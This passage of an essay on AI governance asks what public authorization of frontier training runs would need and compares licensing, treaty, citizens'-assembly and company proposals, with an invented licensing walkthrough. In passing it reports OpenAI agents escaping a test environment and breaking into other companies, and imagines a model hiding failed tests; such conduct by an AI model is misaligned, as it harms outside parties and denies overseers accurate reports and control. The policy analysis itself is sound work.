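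Finally, outsiders can detect a planned balloon flight more easily than a training run. A balloon needs a launch site and a flight plan, so people can find out about it beforehand, as the Sámi Council did. A data centre's neighbour may notice its demand for electricity, but can't tell whether the chips are being used to serve customers or train a new model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz could only guess why Anthropic had not released Model 2. It might have been built for specialised internal work, or the company might have thought it too dangerous. Anthropic's staff had been using the model since at least mid-July, before the report describing it appeared in August.

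## What public authorization of a training run would require

In the autumn of 2026, the two leading American developers held back training. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, by the investor Michael Parekh (2026), reports that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by then. Both delays may have been wise, but each company decided for itself whether to wait and for how long.

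Public authorization would need a body with the right to decide for other people and the power to refuse. The earlier cases and the Buchanan–Keohane standard for international institutions suggest seven requirements:

1. a defined act and threshold
2. information that the developer doesn't control
3. a decider able to refuse
4. representation of people outside the host country
5. conditions, and a power to revoke permission
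6. public reasons
7. redress for harm

### The act and the threshold

A company needs to know which actions require permission. The American policy on dangerous pathogens is too vague on this point. For AI, requiring permission only for release would be too late, because models already act during reinforcement learning and inside the company. But nobody knows at the start of a run exactly what the model will be able to do, so a single permission at that point would cover too much. It makes more sense to require separate permissions to start training, use the model internally and release it.

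The easiest threshold to apply is an amount of computation, which companies plan in advance and inspectors can check, but any fixed amount goes out of date. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to get the same abilities, then after three years they could match a model at today's limit with a twenty-seventh of the computation, and would not need authorization.

Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability. Under his proposal, an agency would block a model that had become too capable without matching gains in safety and security. According to Parekh, Amodei likes this approach because it rewards companies for making models safer. But testers can measure an ability only after the model has acquired it. A law could use a computation threshold to decide who must apply and capability tests to decide whether the run may continue.

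### Evidence from outside the company

People who want to run an experiment tend to judge it safe, as Ron Fouchier did with his bird flu research. Amodei wants the law to place outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors keep examiners inside banks. Anthropic has already let evaluators in voluntarily. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the company's approach will create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that a company can stop inviting evaluators, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The law would have to guarantee access, and a levy on all developers could pay for the evaluators so that none depended on the company they examined.

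Each additional person with access increases the risk that secrets, or the model itself, will leak. A more basic objection is that even evaluators with full access may not be able to tell whether a model is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But the developer faces the same limitations, so they don't justify relying on its assurances instead.

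### Someone who can refuse

The Cambridge lay board's approval of gene splicing mattered because the board could have said no. An agency that licensed training runs would need the same freedom to refuse, which it would probably lose if it also had to promote the industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate bodies.

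It also matters what happens if the agency does nothing. If a company needs a licence, the run can't start until the agency approves it. If the agency only has the power to block runs, a run can start unless the agency acts in time, so an understaffed agency will let dangerous runs through.

Such an agency might refuse too often, because officials get blamed for disasters but rarely for medicines that arrive late. A legislature could correct for this by setting a deadline for decisions and a limit on acceptable risk. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of requiring companies to keep the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster below 1 per cent per month. If the risk stayed just under that limit, the chance of catastrophe would be about 11 per cent in a year and 45 per cent in five years. The figure was only an illustration,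 but Germany's constitutional court, which wanted apocalyptic outcomes practically excluded, would not have accepted it. Elected representatives should decide how much risk to tolerate, even if only specialists can estimate the risk of a particular run.

### A hearing for people abroad

The American government could accept a risk on behalf of Americans by licensing a training run, but a catastrophe caused by the model could also kill people in Brazil and Nigeria. At a minimum, the host country should notify other governments and consult them before it decides, as the International Law Commission's articles on cross-border harm recommend. It could also give those governments seats on the body that reviews the application.

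Foreign governments might abuse these rights. A rival could object just to slow a competitor or use the hearings to learn its secrets, and no government is likely to give rivals a veto over its leading industry. These are strong reasons against a veto but weaker ones against a hearing. As a compromise, a council of foreign governments could send a decision back once, and the host country would then have to wait and answer the objections publicly. The host would still make the final decision, but if it went ahead over the council's objection, it could not claim to have authorized the run on everyone's behalf.

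### Conditions, reasons and redress

Evaluators learn a great deal about a model while it is training, so the agency should be able to attach conditions to its permission and revoke it later. Investors will object that they commit billions of dollars before a run starts. The agency could reduce their uncertainty by listing in advance the test results that would stop a run. A harder problem is that revocation works only while the model stays in data centres that inspectors can reach, because nobody can recall every copy of a model that has been stolen or published.

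The public can't hold an agency to account without knowing why it approved a training run. The American government has so far done much of its AI work in private. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a new process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, though many details were confidential. By October it had grown into what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

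Officials have a legitimate reason to keep some things secret, because a full explanation might tell criminals how to misuse a model. They could still publish the estimated risk, the limit they applied and any dissenting opinions, while withholding the details of dangerous tests. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions.

If a permitted training run harms people, they should be able to claim compensation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that obeying AI laws should not protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone is not enough because it doesn't give companies the right incentives.

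Liability could not cover the largest harms. Anthropic is worth about a trillion dollars, which is $125 for each person on Earth, and after an extinction nobody would be alive to receive compensation. Liability is more useful for lesser harms, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. Few people abroad could afford to sue in an American court, so they would benefit more from a fund that developers paid into beforehand.

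### Who would decide under each proposal

National licensing would leave the decision to the country where the company trains its models. Its practical advantage is that an agency with access to the data centre can enforce its own refusal. Licensing could meet every requirement except a full say for people abroad, which no country can provide by itself.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined five principles for legislation:

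- Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or testers licensed by them, would examine models for dangers such as loss of control, and the government could block both training and release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one.
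- A qualified agency would apply the capability thresholds.

Parekh calls the combination of testing and thresholds "something close to a license to train". It resembles a license only if companies need approval before they train, and a power to block training runs doesn't by itself require that. None of the five principles gives foreigners a part in the decision.

Amodei's waiting period is supposed to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with less and less human help. He proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days, as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models would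 follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would total twelve weeks, while six waits of 90 days would total about eighteen months. Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security research during the wait. The wait gives evaluators time, but someone must also be able to act on what they find.

OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only after proving their safeguards. Parekh points out that they named no role for government and no means of enforcement.

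The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is stricter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would be lifted only after a broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and with "strong public buy-in". Of all the proposals, this comes closest to making public consent a condition. But like the appeal against mirror life, the statement does not specify which public must agree, how to measure that agreement or who would decide that the conditions had been met. The prohibition might also allow a company's next training run if the company expects the model to fall just short of superintelligence.

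An international treaty could provide what the statement lacks. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for a halt, published a draft of an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor smaller ones. That limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so it would forbid every frontier run today. A treaty could instead permit some runs, but governments would have to agree on who grants permission, and the Baruch plan for nuclear research failed over that question.

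### Asking people drawn by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear from experts and then make recommendations. Unlike poll respondents, they have time to learn about the question.

The most relevant model for a worldwide decision is the Global Assembly of 2021, although it dealt with climate change. The organisers drew 100 points on the map by lot, weighted by population. Local organisations recruited several candidates near each point, and a second draw selected 100 members who roughly matched the world's population in age, sex and education. The members came from 49 countries and deliberated online, with interpreters, for 68 hours over eleven weeks. In a declaration for the UN climate conference in Glasgow, they called for enforcement of the Paris climate agreement and for severe environmental destruction to become a crime.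 The declaration was not binding, and governments had not promised to respond to it.

Assemblies on AI have been smaller. In 2023 the People's Panel on AI, eleven people drawn by lot, followed public events around the British government's AI safety summit. Their report, which was also non-binding, recommended a global body in which citizens would sit with experts and governments.

An assembly can have influence if a government has agreed to act on its conclusions. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the abortion law. The assembly could not change the law itself, but its recommendation helped lead parliament to call a referendum, and voters approved the change in 2018. A worldwide assembly on training runs would need a similar connection to a body that can act on its conclusions, and no such body currently exists.

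### What employees and governments have called for

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports over 1,200 signatures. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, but were not yet asking for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. OpenAI replied to the letter that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open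 Letter*).

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
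- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third aims would give outsiders better evidence. Burnham wants "elected governments serving the public" to shape the future of AI, but he has not said that anyone could refuse a training run.

Nothing the United States and China have announced so far concerns permission to train a model. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed to "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military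 decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that the two governments remain far apart.

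In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, ten of them Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, meaning uses and behaviours that nobody should allow, and to enforce them (Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025)). With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached an agreement. The signatories did not specify the red lines, but many of them had signed an earlier statement against AI that autonomously copies itself or carries out cyberattacks, seeks power, or hides its abilities in tests, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Under such an agreement, as under the Partial Test Ban Treaty, anything within the limits would be legal without anyone having authorized it.

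| Proposal or call | Who would decide | What it would authorize or forbid | Say for people abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| National licensing | An agency of the host country | Authorize or refuse each run | Only if the host country grants it |
| Amodei's plan | Government agencies, with licensed testers | Block risky training or release; forbid using a much stronger model to build the next for 60 to 90 days | None in the five principles |
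| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Not specified | Forbid superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Depends on which public counts |
| Draft treaty of November 2025 | Member states | Forbid runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Through member governments |
| Citizens' assembly | People drawn by lot, usually as advisers | Nothing by itself | Yes, if members come from all over the world |
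| "Pacing the Frontier" | Not specified | Nothing yet; prepare tools for slowing down | Through an international effort |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | No run forbidden so far; more disclosure and outside checks | Through G20 governments |
| US–China talks | The two governments | Unspecified guardrails; human involvement in military decisions | None |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Governments, by agreement | Forbid certain uses and behaviours, still to be chosen | Through governments |

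### One training run, from notice to decision

None of these proposals describes a complete procedure, so it helps to imagine one. Northlight, an invented company, wants to train a model with ten times as much computation as its last one. Its home country's parliament has capped the acceptable chance of a worldwide catastrophe at one in a million per training run.

1. **Notice, day 0.** Northlight tells the licensing agency how much computation it will use, what abilities it expects and how it will protect the model. The agency publishes a summary and notifies a council of foreign governments.
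2. **Examination, days 1 to 45.** Evaluators paid from the levy test Northlight's previous model and inspect the data centre. A second team prepares the case against the run, as advocates did in Cambridge's mock trial.
3. **Hearing, days 20 to 50.** *People abroad are heard here.* Foreign governments submit objections through the council. A standing panel of 150 people, drawn by lot from around the world, questions both teams and publishes its opinion.
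4. **Refusal, day 60.** The first team puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten million, and the second at one in ten thousand, because Northlight plans to carry out reinforcement learning on machines connected to the internet. The agency has no good reason to dismiss the higher estimate, so it refuses permission. It publishes its reasons and replies to each foreign objection.
5. **Conditional approval, day 120.** Northlight applies again, this time with isolated machines, and both teams estimate a risk below the limit. *People abroad are heard again.* The council sends the draft decision back because Northlight's staff could use the new model to build its successor at once. The agency adds a 90-day wait, requires three checkpoints and a payment into the compensation fund, and lets training begin.
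6. **Revocation.** At the second checkpoint, evaluators discover that the model has been hiding failed tests. They stop the run that day and report to the agency and the council. Northlight has to apply for permission to resume.
7. **Later decisions.** If Northlight finishes the run, it needs separate permissions for internal use and release, *with another hearing for people abroad each time*.

The fourth step is the most artificial, because nobody can yet estimate the danger of a training run to within a factor of ten. Real evaluators might offer only a list of things they could not rule out. The agency would then have to decide whether the list was short enough, and a parliament's numerical limit would be little help.

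A woman in Dhaka still hasn't consented to Northlight's run. She does have standing, because she had notice of it, her government and the panel could object on her behalf, and the agency had to respond to their objections. But the agency could have overruled every objection, so it had no right to accept the risk for her. Bangladesh could change this by joining a treaty that gave the council the final decision, if Northlight's home country joined too.

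### Rivals, delay and capture

The most common objection to any permission system is that rivals outside it will carry on regardless. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A national licensing law solves this problem among companies in the same country because it binds all of them.

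National licensing doesn't bind companies in other countries. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a procedure like Northlight's added four months to each new generation of models, three generations would use up a twelve-month lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they train partly on the outputs of American models and would have less advanced technology to steal. That is plausible while the Americans lead, but less so as Chinese developers catch up and rely more on their own research. National licensing can therefore start without China, but a long slowdown probably needs an agreement that both sides can check.

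Rivals also don't affect whether a company may expose people to danger. If Northlight's run is too risky, a similar foreign run doesn't make it safer, though it might make refusing authorization less useful.

Delaying a training run can lead to deaths. If a model would lead to a medicine that saves 300,000 people a year, a four-month delay would result in 100,000 deaths. If the delay removed a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, it would prevent 8,000 expected deaths, and by that measure it would be a mistake. If it removed a one-in-ten-thousand chance, it would prevent 800,000 and be well justified. Expected deaths are only a rough guide, but by this measure a long review of every run would be harmful if most runs add little danger. An agency could decide quickly on a model that differed only slightly from one it had already approved, and save the full procedure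 for large steps.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". He described even his company's six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Under a licensing law, a careful company would no longer fall behind its domestic competitors by waiting, because they would have to wait too.

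David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams that a start-up can't, and they can help write thresholds that suit their products. Some supporters of regulation share this worry. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

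The charge is partly right. Anthropic already writes the thresholds that apply to its own models and wants some influence over the law. But Amodei's framework would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. The agency could also stop Anthropic's next training run, which makes it an unlikely way to favor the company. The danger is greatest for a start-up about to reach the frontier, because it would face the full procedure just as it became a serious competitor. Funding evaluators through a levy, publishing the agency's reasons and barring officials from moving straight into jobs at the companies would reduce the risk of capture.

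Sacks's alternative has a similar problem. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and argued that developers are responsible for making their technology safe (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The largest companies would then make the decisions themselves, without needing to capture a regulator.

### Officials who know too little, and one country that decides for all

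AI companies can pay specialists far more than governments do, and they know their own models best. Officials may therefore approve something dangerous or refuse something harmless because they don't understand it. Lifland and colleagues concede that their preferred system, a limit on risk enforced by outside assessors, is more vulnerable to government incompetence or malice than simpler rules. They would therefore start with measures that need less judgment. One is a temporary pause on making models more capable. Another would require companies to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of their computation to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research they publish, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. Auditors could check those shares without knowing how dangerous a model was.

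Simple rules also slow a safe company as much as a reckless one. As officials gain experience, they could move towards judging individual runs. Governments can recruit people able to test frontier models, as Britain has done for its AI Security Institute. The officials who make the final decision don't need the same expertise, just as the Cambridge board didn't, because their job is to decide whether the public should accept the risk.

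The last objection is that a licensing system would let one country, probably the United States, decide for the world. A few companies decide now, so an elected government would be an improvement, but only for its own voters. Some other countries could also intervene. The most advanced AI chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on factories in Taiwan, and the Dutch or Taiwanese government could restrict those exports if it objected to how developers were using the chips. Like the farmer in the balloon example, they would have a veto only because of what they control. Bangladesh controls no comparable export, so its people would depend on the host country's willingness to listen until a treaty gave them a right to be heard.
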